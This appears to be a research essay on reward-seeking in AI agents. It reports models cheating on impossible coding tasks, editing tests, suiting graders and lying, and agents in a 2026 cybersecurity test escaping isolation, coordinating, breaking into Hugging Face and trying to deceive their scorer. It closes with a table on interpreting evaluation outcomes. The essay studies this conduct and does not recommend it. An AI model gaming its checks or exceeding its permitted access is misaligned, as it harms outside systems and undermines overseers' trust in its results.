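Teaching a model good character beforehand doesn't remove the need for these checks. Khursheed and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on flawed programming tasks raised gpt-oss-20b's rate of cheating on one set of impossible problems from 3% to 38%. Models that had first learned a constitution with a rule against gaming evaluations also learned to cheat on such problems, and automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating. But they cheated less than gpt-oss-20b on simple written tasks unlike those in the training.

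### The Hugging Face incident

The most striking case outside a designed experiment dates from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined why the agents acted as they did.

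Many of the agents had tasks that they could not solve as intended. They could already produce the expected answers by other means, but believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained improperly, so they wanted to know how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer. This interest was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, while about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or the records of other agents. Some also wanted to help other agents.

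These figures come from an AI system that read the agents' reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check its classifications carefully. They also report that the system often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing. Any ambiguity in the agents' stated reasoning makes the figures less certain too.

The agents' actions are more informative than their descriptions of them. They already had answers that would have satisfied a simple scorer, but they held back from submitting them because of a mistaken belief about the actual scorer. Their behaviour thus depended on what they thought the scorer would accept, which fits the definition of reward-seeking, although no comparison group held a different belief.

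However, a wish for a high score of their own doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts so that others could learn from the results. One reasoned that its chances were already close to zero, but others described such acts as altruistic. Wijk and colleagues also report that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and hoped that something interesting would turn up. The researchers didn't investigate how training had produced these tendencies. The impossible tasks matter too, because an agent that can't succeed honestly doesn't have to choose between honest success and a higher score.

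### Turner's predictions

Turner would count his main prediction wrong if ordinary reinforcement learning produced a system that chose reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time and also tried to influence the reward signal.

A second prediction is that such behaviour would come from imitating stories about AI. It fails if a system meets the first standard and researchers show that imitation isn't responsible. They could do this by reproducing the result in a model whose pretraining text contained nothing about AI, by reliably removing the stereotype of the misbehaving AI and finding that the behaviour remains, or by tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

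The results of 2026 come closer to the first standard than the 2024 study did, but none of those described here meets it:

- The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in order to finish the task. Finishing and reward were on the same side, so it never had to choose between them.
- Some of Højmark and colleagues' other evaluations do set reward against the user's request. On those designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints acted to suit the grader in 39 to 42% of transcripts, well short of 70%. They also looked for the grading code and read it in up to a third of samples, but reading it doesn't alter the signal.
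- Redwood's models edited tests and left the intended task undone, which comes closest. Højmark and colleagues don't report how often the models would do this across varied settings, and one could argue about whether training with editable test files counts as ordinary.
- The agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted to deceive or tamper with their scorer, but many had impossible tasks, so completing the task honestly was not an option.

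So the evidence has not refuted Turner's prediction. But a model could not meet his standard and still lie whenever it expects its grader to reward lying, as the late o3 checkpoint did.

### How to read each outcome

| Outcome | What it supports | What could still explain it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| High scores and good conduct on ordinary tests | Competence while the grader rewards the intended behaviour | An aligned model and a reward-seeker would both produce it |
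| The model writes that it wants reward | A reason to run the contrastive test | Loose wording, imitation, or reward as a means |
| The model never mentions reward | Very little | It may act on beliefs it doesn't write down |
| No gap between the two copies | No reward-seeking on these tasks, if the copies recall the documents while working | Beliefs too weak to act on |
| One gap in the grader's favour | The model gives the grader some weight | Bias in the documents, or a leaning that the model had before the training in question |
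| A gap that grows during training, but only in pairings with the grader | Training increased reward-seeking | Later checkpoints may absorb or recall documents better |
| A large gap on honesty | The model's honesty depends on what it expects the grader to reward | The motive may be reward itself or something that reward protects |
| Tampering only where training paid for it | A learned habit | A general wish for reward that has had no other opportunity to show itself |
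| Misconduct that no grader rewards | A problem other than reward-seeking | The model may believe that some grader approves |
| More reward over finishing the task in most settings, with attempts to change the signal | A reward maximiser, to which the argument from tampering applies | Instructions, or training on examples, may have produced it |
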